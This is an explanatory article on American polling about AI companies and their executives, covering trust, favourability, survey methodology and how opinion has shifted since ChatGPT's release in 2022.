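# Public attitudes toward AI companies and their leaders, and when criticism of them becomes socially acceptable

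## The companies, their leaders and the basic concepts

AI companies, which people in the field also call "labs", are firms that develop general-purpose AI models. Public attitudes toward them are what ordinary people think of these firms and the executives who run them. A general-purpose model is software trained on enormous quantities of text and images that can answer questions, write and program. Most people encounter these models as chatbots, and the best known is OpenAI's ChatGPT.

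Few Americans had reason to hold an opinion of OpenAI or its rival Anthropic before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Many now hold a low one, and a common perception is that anyone can attack these companies without risk. That perception combines the question of how far opinion has turned against AI companies and their leaders with the question of whether people who are openly hostile to them now risk losing friends, a job, a research grant or an election. The answers can differ, because many people who dislike an unpopular company may keep quiet. Most of the evidence on both questions is American.

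### Who the polls ask about

Much of the long-run evidence comes from Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation in Washington. In its *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults, 49% said they use AI chatbots. The table lists the main chatbots, the share of adults who use each one, the company that makes it and the leader pollsters tend to name.

| Company | Chatbot | US adults who use it | Leader |
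|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT | 44% | Sam Altman |
| Google | Gemini | 24% | Sundar Pichai |
| Microsoft | Copilot | 17% | Satya Nadella |
| Meta | Meta AI | 14% | Mark Zuckerberg |
| xAI | Grok | 8% | Elon Musk |
| Anthropic | Claude | 6% | Dario Amodei |

Some of these companies were already widely known for other products. Google runs the dominant search engine, Meta owns Facebook and Instagram, and Microsoft makes Windows. OpenAI and Anthropic have no such earlier reputation to help or hurt them.

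Pollsters often ask about a wider group than this. In August 2026 the broadcaster CNBC and Generation Lab, a firm that surveys young adults, asked Americans aged 18 to 34 about nine executives. Gizmodo and Common Dreams reported that the list included the six in the table, with Musk listed as head of the rocket company SpaceX. The other three were Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which designs the chips that most large models run on, and Alex Karp and Peter Thiel of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, armies and businesses. Neither Nvidia nor Palantir mainly makes general-purpose models, so a headline about "AI leaders" may partly describe attitudes toward people outside the AI companies proper.

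A handful of executives get so much attention partly because AI became popular so quickly. In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, 26% of Americans told Pew they had heard a lot about AI; by February 2026, 48% said so. The share who had ever used ChatGPT rose from 18% in July 2023 to 34% in early 2025. A technology that almost nobody had used became an everyday product within about three years, and a few people did much of the public talking about its future.

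AI executives often made alarming predictions. In *Why Does Everyone Hate AI?*, the economist Paul Krugman cites Amodei's warning in a 2025 interview that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment as high as 20% within one to five years. Krugman thinks Amodei and Altman promoted such visions to impress investors and scare businesses into buying. He is guessing at their motives, and they may have believed what they said. Either way, the public heard the forecast from the people selling the product. Amodei's case fits this account fairly well. Only 6% of Americans were using Claude in February 2026, yet pollsters list him beside the heads of Google and Meta, so his chatbot's reach alone can hardly explain his prominence. Not every executive talked this way, and Nadella has publicly criticised the habit of announcing the end of white-collar work while asking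 for all the electricity.

Musk and Zuckerberg were already well known, and Krugman argues that the public ties AI to a class of very rich technology owners whose power it already resents. Other AI leaders are less familiar to the public than one might assume. The *National CEO Poll* (2025), from the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group critical of the large technology firms, found that 36% were not sure what they thought of Altman. The poll was taken in June 2025, two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, when Altman had already come to represent the industry in the news.

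### Three objects of opinion

Opinions of AI, AI companies and their leaders are separate, though much loose commentary conflates them. Someone may use ChatGPT every day to plan meals and fix spreadsheets without trusting OpenAI with her data or having any opinion of Altman.

In Pew's surveys, chatbot use rose while confidence in AI companies stayed flat. In August 2024, 33% of Americans had ever used a chatbot. By February 2026, 49% said they do use one, which is a stricter measure because it leaves out people who tried a chatbot once and gave up. The share with little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly was 59% both times. Users don't seem to be reluctant, as about three-quarters of them enjoy chatbots at least somewhat.

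Opinions of the technology itself also vary with what a survey asks. The same respondents who find chatbots useful are pessimistic about AI's effect on society over the next twenty years, which 16% expect to be positive and 40% expect to be negative. They are less pessimistic about their own lives, with 23% expecting a good effect and 31% a bad one. Morning Consult's *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026) measures trust in AI itself, and found that the share of people who do not trust it at all rose nine points in less than a year. That question does not measure trust in particular companies such as OpenAI or Google.

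The company question also has to be read carefully, because "US companies" that "develop and use" AI include a bank with a chatbot on its website and a hospital that uses software to read scans. Questions about leaders are similarly broad. In the Pew report *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*, Ludwig (2026) reports that 33% have confidence in "tech leaders" to act in the public's interest, a group that includes many people who have never trained an AI model.

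### Liking, trusting and speaking up

Favourability is whether a person's overall view of a company or leader is positive or negative. Pollsters usually offer four answers, from very favourable to very unfavourable, and calculate net favourability by subtracting the total unfavourable share from the total favourable share. In the Tech Oversight Project poll, 14% viewed Altman favourably and 50% unfavourably, for a net favourability of minus 36. For better-known leaders, fewer people tend to be undecided and opinions tend to be stronger. *How Americans view Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg* (Sakla, 2025) found that 54% viewed Musk unfavourably and two-thirds viewed Zuckerberg unfavourably.

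Trust is the expectation that a company or leader will act responsibly or in the public interest. It is different from liking, since you may find your surgeon rude and still want her to do the operation. According to *What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025), a review of survey research on AI, researchers measure trust by asking about another party's reliability, integrity or competence. A person could rate a company differently on each, for example by thinking Google competent to build a powerful model but doubting that it will be honest about the risks.

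The meaning of a trust poll therefore depends on what it asks people to trust someone *to do*. The CNBC question, according to TechSpot, was whether each leader would act responsibly on AI. A respondent can admire Musk's rockets and still answer no without contradiction. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) names no task, so respondents have to supply their own.

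Social cost is the approval, friends, work, funding or votes that a speaker loses by voicing an opinion. For example, a parent who criticises a popular local school in the neighbourhood group chat may get fewer invitations from neighbours. Surveys seldom measure this directly for AI, but Pew asked a related question when it surveyed people who do not use chatbots about their reasons. Only 3% called fear of others' judgement a major reason and 11% a minor one, while 85% said it was not a reason. These answers concern the penalty for using AI, as seen by people who mostly do not want to use it, and do not show what someone might lose by criticising the companies.

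Criticism is socially acceptable when the speaker can expect little or no social penalty from a given audience. Krugman recounts how students loudly booed Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, when he heralded the coming of AI in a graduation speech. The students were in a crowd, among friends, and about to leave the institution. A Google engineer who booed the same speech at a staff meeting would have had more reason to fear the consequences. So the claim that "it is now acceptable to criticise AI companies" is incomplete without a specified speaker and audience.

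A second-order belief is a belief about what other people believe. In an office, for example, everyone may privately dislike an AI firm but assume the others admire it, so nobody criticizes it. Psychologists call this shared error pluralistic ignorance. It matters because many people speak up only once enough others are doing so. Ordinary opinion polls record only people's own views. Dreksler and colleagues note that climate researchers have measured both actual and perceived support for action to find out what holds it back, and they suggest similar work on AI.

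### From the early internet to the techlash

Americans adopted the internet quickly and mostly liked it. A Pew report from January 1999, *The Internet News Audience Goes Ordinary*, found that 61% liked computers and technology, 26% had mixed feelings and 6% disliked them. That spring, Pew's *1999 Millennium Survey* asked about changes of the previous ten years. Of the 789 people asked about the internet, 69% called it a change for the better and 18% a change for the worse. Pew's *Technology Triumphs, Morality Falters* reports that three-quarters of those under 50 approved of the internet, compared with barely half of those aged 65 and over.

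The public did not welcome every invention. In the same survey, 48% thought nuclear energy had been a change for the better, and 19% thought so of nuclear weapons. A narrow majority, 54%, already feared at least to some extent that others were using computers to invade their privacy, though people who went online worried less than people who did not.

Krugman cites the public's warmth toward the internet in 1999 to argue that hostility to AI goes beyond the usual nerves about new technology. He is probably right about the direction, since the gap between 69% approval then and 16% optimism now is too wide for wording alone to explain. But the comparison is rough, because the 1999 question asked people to judge what the internet had done so far, while Pew's 2026 question asks them to forecast the next twenty years and lets them answer "equally positive and negative", as 31% did.

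Pew Research Center's 2015 report *Beyond Distrust* is a useful starting point for attitudes toward technology companies, as distinct from technology. It found that 71% of Americans said these companies were having a positive effect on the way things were going in the country. Only small businesses did better, at 82%, among the ten institutions outside government on Pew's list. Large corporations got 33%. Apple, Google and Facebook were already very large corporations, but people evidently did not think of them that way. Democrats and Republicans both approved of technology companies, although they disagreed about unions, churches and universities.

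Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies' impact* found that by July 2019 the positive share had dropped to 50%, and the negative share had nearly doubled from 17% to 33%. Journalists used the word "techlash" for the turn of press and public against the large technology companies from about 2017. UPI (2019), the news agency, linked the fall to scandals such as Cambridge Analytica, in which a political consultancy got hold of the personal data of tens of millions of Facebook users. That scandal involved two of the main complaints against the companies, about privacy and about elections. The third was the power of social media over what people see and say. In 2018, 55% of Americans said technology companies had too much power and influence, and 72% thought it likely that social media sites censored political views they disliked.

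Pew's two surveys were four years apart, so they cannot show which scandal caused the decline. Opinion fell in both parties, with 54% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans still seeing a positive effect in 2019. The discontent has lasted, and *Majority of Americans Say Social Media Companies, News Outlets Have Too Much* (St. Aubin, 2026) reports that about seven in ten think social media firms have too much political power.

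Shortly before ChatGPT appeared, the public was evenly split on technology companies, with 49% positive and 47% negative, according to figures Pew Research Center published in November 2022. The negative share had been 33% in 2019, but the two figures are not directly comparable and should not be read as a second collapse. In 2019 people answered an interviewer, and 18% volunteered that the effect was mixed or neutral, or gave no opinion. The later figures come from an online panel whose members choose between positive and negative, so most undecided people end up on one side or the other. The difference is large among Republicans, 44% of whom were positive in Pew's 2019 telephone poll, compared with 58% in its online series for the same year.

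The firms that launched chatbots after November 2022 thus met a public that had already become skeptical of technology companies. The sector's reputation did not visibly worsen further in ChatGPT's first year. Pew Research Center's *From Businesses and Banks to Colleges and Churches* (2024) reports that in January 2024, 53% of Americans rated technology companies' effect on the country as positive, slightly more than before the chatbot's release.

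## How surveys measure opinion of AI companies

The results of a poll about an AI company such as OpenAI can depend on whom the pollster asks, how they word the question, which answers they allow, how they correct for people who did not take part, and how they summarize the replies. Pew's switch from telephone interviews to a web panel changed its results on technology companies. Polls on AI companies differ from one another in many more ways than interview method.

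### Choosing and weighting the sample

The most reliable samples start with addresses or phone numbers picked at random. The pollster invites the people there to join a panel, so almost any adult could be included. Pew Research Center (2026) recruits its panel this way and has supplied tablets and data plans to members without home internet. An opt-in panel consists of people who signed up to take surveys, usually for small rewards. It is cheaper and faster, but people who like taking online surveys may also be more comfortable with chatbots. Some firms mix the two methods. The polling firm Verasight recruited the respondents for *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) through random addresses, random text messages and targeted online recruitment.

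Academic studies of opinion on AI often use weaker samples than big pollsters do. Dreksler and colleagues had sampling details for 112 studies, nearly all of them academic. Only 18% used random samples. Another 39% made some effort to match an online sample to the population, and 43% used unmatched online samples.

A random sample never matches the country exactly, because some people are easier to reach than others. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others. If half the people who answer have degrees but only 35% of adults do, each graduate counts as 0.7 of a person and everyone else as 1.3. If 40% of the graduates and 20% of the others like a company, the raw result is 30% and the weighted result is 27%.

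Americans' trust in AI companies varies considerably with income. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) presents a Morning Consult survey that asked Americans whether they could trust these companies to use AI responsibly. Trust exceeded distrust by 11 points among people earning $100,000 or more, while distrust exceeded trust by 22 points among those earning under $50,000. A sample that overrepresented the higher-income group by ten percentage points and underrepresented the lower-income group by the same amount would therefore overstate net trust by about three points.

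Weighting corrects a sample only for the traits the pollster includes. Verasight weighted its April poll by age, race, sex, income, education, region and type of area. For its *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), it added party and 2024 vote, which matter because Republicans trust AI brands more than Democrats do. Weighting also reduces precision, because the result depends more on fewer people. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a randomly recruited panel of 1,330 adults and reported a design effect of 1.68. The survey was therefore as precise as a simple random sample of about 790 people (1,330 divided by 1.68), with a margin of error of about 3.5 points instead of 2.7. That margin covers only random sampling error, and a badly worded question can distort the results more.

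### The question and the permitted answers

Pew Research Center offers six answers to its question about confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. In February 2026, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence, 25% chose "some", 8% chose "a great deal" or "quite a bit", and 6% were not sure. The share with confidence in the companies is therefore a third if "some" counts as confidence and 8% if it doesn't.

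Leaving out a middle answer when reporting a result can mislead readers. Dreksler and colleagues give the example of a British government survey in which 43% of adults thought AI's risks and benefits were equal, 28% saw more risks, and 14% saw more benefits. Reporting only the last two figures would show pessimists outnumbering optimists two to one but omit the largest group.

Some polls offer no middle answer. In June, Verasight asked whether AI is having a positive impact on society and allowed only degrees of agreement or disagreement. About 41% agreed and 60% disagreed. When Pew asked about the next twenty years and included a middle answer, 16% were positive and 40% negative. The longer time span accounts for some of the difference, but a forced choice can make the public look both more favorable and more hostile to AI.

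Pollsters can test the effect of wording by giving two versions of a question to random halves of a sample. Verasight did this with a proposal to require AI companies to give half their stock to a publicly owned fund. Support was 69% when the question credited the plan to "a Senator" and 64% when it named Bernie Sanders. With about 850 people in each half, chance could produce a gap that size, so naming Sanders made little difference, if any.

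### One result, several headlines

Verasight's April poll shows how much depends on the final step, the summary. The firm asked 2,000 adults how favourable or unfavourable their opinion was of several technology executives, and allowed them to say that they did not know the person. For Altman, Verasight reported these answers:

| Answer | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Very favourable | 6.3% |
| Somewhat favourable | 11.4% |
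| Neither | 23.9% |
| Somewhat unfavourable | 11.2% |
| Very unfavourable | 16.6% |
| Not familiar with him | 30.6% |

The two favourable answers about Altman add up to 17.7%, and the two unfavourable ones to 27.8%. Another 24% of respondents were neither favourable nor unfavourable, and 31% were unfamiliar with him. In round numbers, his net favourability is 18 minus 28, or minus 10.

Only 45.5% of adults expressed a favourable or unfavourable view of Altman. Counting only those adults gives 39% favourable and 61% unfavourable, for a net score of minus 22. A third method excludes people who have never heard of him but keeps those who feel neutral.

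| Who counts | Favourable | Unfavourable | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 18% | 28% | −10 |
| Adults who know of him | 26% | 40% | −15 |
| Adults with a view either way | 39% | 61% | −22 |

Of 1,000 typical American adults, 278 dislike Altman, and 455 have an opinion of him. One newspaper could therefore report that fewer than three in ten Americans dislike him, and another that six in ten Americans with an opinion of him do, and both would be right. The share of all adults is better for judging how widespread the hostility is, while the share of those with an opinion better shows which way they lean. Neither figure shows that just over half of adults have no view of him.

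The net score also doesn't show how strongly people feel. Three-fifths of Altman's critics chose "very unfavourable", while about a third of his admirers chose "very favourable". Because the net score combines two uncertain numbers, its margin of error (roughly three points in this poll) is wider than either of theirs.

A poll by the campaign group Tech Oversight (2025) gave Altman a net score of minus 36, much worse than his result in Verasight's poll ten months later. Undecided respondents explain only part of the gap, since among people with a view, 22% were favourable in Tech Oversight's poll and 39% in Verasight's. Tech Oversight's published results include "not sure" but no neutral answer, so some mildly negative people may have picked a side in that poll and "neither" in Verasight's. Opinion may also have changed between the two polls. As a campaign group, Tech Oversight has an interest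 in a bad result, which is a reason to give its figure less weight when it stands alone.

### When the only choices are trust and distrust

CNBC polled 1,088 young adults about nine leaders, and a majority distrusted each one, Euronews (2026) reports. According to Gizmodo, about 70% distrusted Jensen Huang of Nvidia. But in Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Jensen Huang is* (2026), only 12% viewed him unfavourably, while 18% viewed him favourably, 25% were neutral and 45% did not know who he was.

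The two polls covered different age groups and asked different things, so we should expect some gap. Musk is a useful comparison because almost everyone knows him. About 70% of the young adults also distrusted him, and Verasight's *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026) found that 47% of adults viewed him unfavourably and 2% were unfamiliar with him. The gap between the two polls is about 23 points for Musk and 58 for Huang. The most likely reason for Huang's larger gap is that many people who had barely heard of him chose "don't trust". That is a sensible answer, since few of us trust strangers with important things, but in a headline about distrust it sounds like a judgement on his conduct.

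The same caution applies to Amodei's result. TechSpot reports that 24% of the young adults trusted him, but Verasight's *Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is* (2026) found that 12% of respondents viewed him favourably, 13% viewed him unfavourably and 50% were unfamiliar with him.

Trust questions give milder results when people can decline to judge. Morning Consult asks whether respondents trust a brand to do the right thing and accepts "don't know" or "no opinion" as answers. In March and April 2026, Laughlin reports, 32% trusted OpenAI, 23% distrusted it and 44% had no opinion. For Anthropic, 73% had no opinion, and more of the rest trusted it than distrusted it. But when Morning Consult asked in May about trust in "AI companies" as a group to use AI responsibly, distrust led by 14 points. People can evidently be wary of an industry without disliking particular firms in it,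 perhaps because they associate the industry with job losses and the firms with useful apps.

Recalculating a result for only some of the respondents, as with Altman's 61%, can make a little-known company look widely distrusted. About 11% of all adults distrusted xAI, and 80% had no opinion. When Morning Consult counted only adults who had heard of each brand, distrust of xAI rose to 37%, the fifth highest of 3,198 brands.

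### How little people know about the companies

For *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (2026), the Caltech political scientists Alvarez, Clark and Halsey asked 2,187 registered voters which companies they had heard of. They ran the survey in March 2026 on YouGov's online panel. Their list had ten real companies and an invented one, Moros, to catch people who tick boxes at random or pretend to recognize companies.

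Only 1.8% claimed to have heard of Moros, so the other answers are probably honest. At least 92% had heard of each of the older giants: Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Apple and Meta. Fewer had heard of OpenAI (74%), Nvidia (54%), Anthropic (47%), the Chinese developer DeepSeek (42%) and xAI (15%). Awareness among all adults may be lower still, because people who don't register to vote tend to follow the news less.

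Recognition of these names also varies by party, education and gender. Democrats were 20 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of Anthropic, and people with postgraduate degrees were 26 points more likely than those who left education after high school. Men were more aware than women of every AI company on the list. A poll that reports only the views of people with an opinion of Anthropic therefore overrepresents Democrats, men and people with more education.

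Product names are better known than company names. In June, Verasight found that 90% of adults had heard of "ChatGPT (OpenAI)" and 51% of "Grok (xAI / Elon Musk)". The second figure is more than three times the share of voters who recognised xAI by its own name. Asking about "xAI, the maker of Grok" would therefore draw answers from many people who otherwise couldn't give one, but they might be judging the chatbot or Musk instead of the company. People rarely think of the companies when asked about AI in general. When Pew asked people for the first kind of AI that came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots and 1% technology companies.

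Verasight's June survey also asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to decide if an Anthropic model was safe. Thirty per cent chose the government and 14% Anthropic, but 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation. Only 35% were unsure when asked who should generally have the final say in such disputes, so many people gave an opinion on the general question without knowing enough about the particular case.

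Surveys can also find out whether people have opinions by letting them talk. For *Americans on AI, in their own words* (May 2026), the political consultancy Slingshot Strategies recorded 1,087 adults answering questions aloud, then transcribed and sorted their answers. One question listed six companies, along with the chatbots most of them make, and asked whether people had strong feelings about any of them. Most had little to say because they did not know enough to tell the companies apart. Those with opinions talked about ethics, privacy, surveillance and profit, and were most critical of Palantir and xAI.

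The question asked for "strong feelings", which may have put off people with mild ones. Still, people can come up with an opinion on the spot when given a box to tick, and an interview puts pressure on them to say something. The interviews and the Caltech survey together suggest that many answers about individual AI companies are first reactions, which a single news story could change.

The interviews also showed a wording effect, as two questions about AI in war gave background that favoured different answers. Respondents mostly opposed the use of AI in war when Slingshot Strategies asked about it in connection with Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. When a later question described how the military had used AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran, support for the practice was the most common position.

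### Why Pew and Ipsos disagreed

In 2025, Ipsos found Americans almost evenly split on AI, with 42% seeing more benefits and 41% seeing more drawbacks. Pew's results that year seemed much more negative, with 50% of Americans more concerned than excited about AI and only 10% more excited than concerned.

Ipsos and Pew asked different questions. Ipsos asked people whether they agreed that "products and services using artificial intelligence have more benefits than drawbacks", as quoted in Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index report*. Pew asked how people felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. A person can find a translation app worth having and still feel uneasy about where AI is going. Ipsos's own results are consistent with this, since 52% of its respondents worldwide said in 2025 that AI products made them nervous, according to Stanford HAI.

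Pew also lets respondents say they are equally concerned and excited, an answer that comparisons often leave out. In its latest survey, reported by Euronews, 52% were more concerned than excited, 9% were more excited than concerned and 37% felt both equally. The ratio of concerned to excited respondents, more than five to one, therefore excludes over a third of the public.

For *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, the research group Second Raven asked 500 American adults in October 2025 whether they agreed with the Ipsos statement, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking of. Overall, 50% agreed that the benefits were greater and 20% disagreed. Among people who had considered only the effects on individuals, such as saving time at work, 62% agreed and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who had also considered effects on society, such as lost jobs, 31% agreed and 39% disagreed.

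On those figures, if the share thinking about society rose from 36% to 60% and each group went on answering as before, overall agreement would fall from 50% to about 43%. Second Raven expects something like this as AI spreads into hiring, policing and elections. But its study did not direct anyone to think about society. People who already disliked AI may be quicker to bring up lost jobs. If so, drawing everyone's attention to job losses would change fewer minds than calculated. The repeat also found only half as much disagreement as Ipsos had, and the difference between the two groups doesn't explain this.

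### Opinions people keep to themselves

All these methods depend on people saying what they think. *The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence on when they don't. People change their answers because they fear consequences such as losing a job, want others to think well of them, or want to think well of themselves. They do this more with a live interviewer. In a Norwegian study of a local election, 4.2% of people interviewed by telephone falsely claimed to have voted, compared with 2.8% of those who answered online.

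A list experiment is the best-known way around the problem. The researcher randomly divides respondents into two groups and gives each a list of statements. The lists contain the same harmless statements, except that the second group's also includes a sensitive one. Respondents report how many of the statements are true of them, but not which ones. In an example from Bursztyn and colleagues, the harmless statements are about liking coffee, owning a pet and having travelled abroad, and the sensitive one is about having used illegal drugs. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.3, the difference of 0.5 means that about half the respondents have used drugs, but the researcher can't tell which respondents they are.

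List experiments protect privacy but are less precise than direct questions, because the harmless items add noise. In a poll of 2,000 people, a list experiment might have a margin of error of eight points where a direct question has two. Some respondents lose count or get confused, and the odd format can make people suspect that the question is sensitive. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that checked list experiments against the truth about each individual, and in both the direct question was more accurate. In one, on tax evasion by Ugandan firms, about 18% of the admissions of evasion from the list method were false, compared with 5% from direct questions.

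Populace, an American think tank, collected more than 19,000 responses for its *Social Pressure Index* (2024), which used list experiments to estimate private opinion and compared the estimates with answers to ordinary poll questions. When asked directly, 22% of Americans said they trusted the government to tell them the truth, but the private estimate was only 4%. For the media, the figures were 24% and 7%. The gap was smaller on whether the country was heading in the wrong direction, which 65% said openly and an estimated 69% believed privately. Given the method's record, a figure as low as 4% is better read as "very few" than as an exact percentage.

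Researchers can ask people what they think others believe. In *Todd Rose knows your private opinions*, Rose, the founder of Populace, told Weigel (2025) that his team asks people what they think most others would say, and that the guesses are usually far off. A more careful method is to survey a group, ask its members to guess how many gave a certain answer, and pay a bonus for close guesses. If 60% of a company's staff distrust OpenAI and the average guess is 35%, the 25-point error is pluralistic ignorance.

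Bursztyn and colleagues also describe a way to separate what people believe about others' opinions from what they believe about others' honesty. Some respondents estimate how many people *would say* they agree with a policy, and the rest estimate how many *would truly agree*. If the two sets of estimates are similar, respondents don't think others are hiding much.

Researchers have begun to use these methods on AI, mostly to study who uses it. *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) used a list experiment to study cheating with chatbots among Vietnamese undergraduates. *Underreporting of AI use* surveyed 338 university students about their own use of AI and their peers' use, and the two answers differed by 30 points. KQED, a Californian public broadcaster, points out that the students may have been hiding their own use, overestimating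 everyone else's, or both.

*Underestimation of Others' Attitudes Toward AI* (2026), the closest work on opinions, combined a survey of 309 people with three laboratory experiments. Participants consistently underestimated how much other people liked AI, which made them less willing to adopt it. The study was about the technology, but if people make the same error about AI companies, some of the companies' critics have fewer allies than they think.

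Nobody appears to have published a list experiment or a study of paid guesses about AI companies or their leaders. None of the 64 statements in Populace's 2024 index mentions AI or technology companies. *Hidden Topics* (2026) applies list experiments to sensitive beliefs about AI, but its respondents are language models. It is therefore unknown whether ordinary polls overstate or understate how much people dislike these companies, and whether people who dislike them realise how many others do.

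## Trust in AI companies since 2022

Most Americans distrusted businesses' use of AI in 2023, and most still do. Distrust eased between 2023 and 2025, then partly returned in 2026. Attitudes by party and age have changed more than the overall level. Democrats and Republicans were equally wary of companies that develop and use AI in 2024 and are now 12 points apart, and adults under 30 have gone from about average to the least trusting age group. In Britain, opinion of AI companies seems to have worsened much faster.

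### The longest series

Since 2023, Gallup and Bentley University have asked Americans, "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" (Bentley University, *Business in Society Report 2026*). Respondents can answer "a lot", "some", "not much" or "not at all". They belong to the Gallup Panel, which recruits its members at random.

In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT came out, Bentley-Gallup surveyed 5,458 adults. Tech.co's *Survey* reports that 79% answered "not much" or "not at all" when asked about their trust, which leaves about 21% with at least some trust. That share had risen to 31% by 2025, according to Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2025* (2025), but fell to 27% in May 2026, when Gallup interviewed 3,270 adults. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes this as a halt to two years of gradual improvement. Trust was still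 somewhat higher than in 2023 or 2024.

The fall is small but probably real. With samples of about 3,000 in both years, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than three points. But AI may not have caused all of it. "Businesses" is a broad word, and respondents may have been thinking of their bank or supermarket. Americans' views of business in general also worsened that year. The share who see businesses as a positive force in people's lives fell from 65% to 61%, and the share who trust them to act in society's best interest fell from 43% to 41%.

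In the same surveys, the share of Americans who thought AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Opinion of AI is almost back to its 2023 level, while businesses have kept six of the ten points of trust they gained.

### Pew's steady figure

The question that Pew Research Center has asked twice, about confidence in US companies, comes closer to the AI companies themselves. The share with little or no confidence was 59% both times, and the individual answers barely moved either:

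| Confidence in US companies | August 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A great deal | 2% | 2% |
| Quite a bit | 6% | 6% |
| Some | 24% | 25% |
| Not too much | 39% | 38% |
| None | 20% | 21% |
| Not sure | 8% | 6% |

Pew's steady result is compatible with Gallup's rise and fall. Pew did not ask the question between its two surveys, so it would have missed a temporary recovery. In Gallup's series, trust in 2026 was somewhat higher than in 2023 or 2024 but lower than in 2025, so whether trust appears to have risen or fallen depends on the starting year.

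Over the same period, the share of Americans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively rose from 62% to 67%. Companies thus went from roughly level with the government to slightly ahead of it, although confidence in them did not rise.

### Reputation scores

People can think a company has a good reputation without trusting it much. The main source of reputation scores for individual AI companies is the Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking by the news site Axios and the polling firm Harris. In December 2025, Harris asked 6,226 Americans to name the two companies with the best reputations and the two with the worst. The 100 companies mentioned most often made the list, so a company can be included because many people named it as one of the worst. In February and March 2026, another 18,523 people each rated two listed companies they knew on six aspects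 of reputation. Harris combined the ratings into one score per company, using about 325 raters for each.

OpenAI first made the list in 2024, ranking 68th with a score of 71.8. Axios' *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* (2024) reports scores of 77.6 for Google's parent company Alphabet, 77.5 for Microsoft and 59.6 for Meta, which puts OpenAI closer to Alphabet than to Meta. Nvidia ranked first overall with 81.2, and first for "vision" and "growth", but eighth for trust.

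Axios reports that in 2026 OpenAI ranked 68th again and Anthropic entered the list at 15th. OpenAI's reputation may have changed even though its rank did not, because other companies may have risen or fallen and Harris changed how it measured reputation. Harris asked about nine aspects of reputation in 2024, according to Axios (2024), and about six in 2026.

Anthropic's high rank also needs a caveat, because only people who say they are familiar with a company can rate it. Fewer than half of registered voters had even heard of Anthropic that March, and those who had were more often Democrats and people with postgraduate degrees. Harris weights each company's raters to resemble the adult population on key demographics, which should correct for some of this, but weighting cannot correct for interest. For example, the only retired teachers who rate Anthropic may be those who follow AI news closely.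 Fifteenth place is good evidence that people who know the company tend to think well of it, but weak evidence of how everyone else would judge it.

### Who should decide about AI

The largest single survey comes from one of the companies. Anthropic (2026) commissioned YouGov to question 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. That was the lowest figure for any institution on the list:

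| Institution | Trust it to make decisions about AI |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% |
| Federal government | 20% |
| International bodies | 20% |
| State and local government | 19% |
| AI companies | 15% |

The sample is large enough to compare states, and its national margin of error is only 0.6 points. But the respondents came from YouGov's online panel, and a large sample does not correct for the people an online panel misses. Americans who are rarely online probably use AI less, and Anthropic found that the heaviest users were the most trusting. The true figure could therefore be a little lower than 15%.

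Anthropic has an interest in the subject. It sells AI and advocates mandatory safety tests and government power to block dangerous systems, proposals that look more reasonable if the public does not want companies in charge. But a company gains little from reporting that its industry came last. Nothing in the published method suggests that Anthropic biased the result, though a repeat by a pollster with no stake in it would be useful.

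Question wording affects the results more than who sponsored the survey. In Pew's survey, a third of Americans had at least some confidence in companies to act responsibly, about twice the share in Anthropic's survey who trusted companies to make decisions about AI. People can trust companies to act responsibly and still want someone else to set the rules. This distinction probably also explains why the two surveys ranked companies and the government in opposite orders. Pew asked whether the government could regulate AI effectively, and fewer people had confidence in that than in companies to act responsibly. When Anthropic asked who should make the decisions, the government ranked higher. Many Americans seem to see the government as the more legitimate authority without thinking it would regulate AI very well.

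Answers to Anthropic's other questions fit this reading. Asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47% of respondents put legal liability for AI companies among their top three choices, more than chose any other option. Overall, 71% wanted the government involved in developing and regulating AI. Among people who used AI daily both at work and at home, who trust the industry more than other people do, the figure was 74%.

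### How the parties changed places

Behind Pew's steady national figure, Democrats and Republicans moved in opposite directions. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, give the shares of each party with little or no confidence, counting independents who lean toward it:

| Little or no confidence in | Party | August 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | Republicans | 60% | 53% |
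| | Democrats | 59% | 65% |
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | Republicans | 70% | 61% |
| | Democrats | 54% | 74% |

Republicans make up 45% of Pew's weighted sample and Democrats 49%. A seven-point drop in distrust of companies among Republicans therefore lowers the national figure by about 3.2 points, and a six-point rise among Democrats raises it by about 2.9. The national figure hardly moves, even though distrust changed in both parties.

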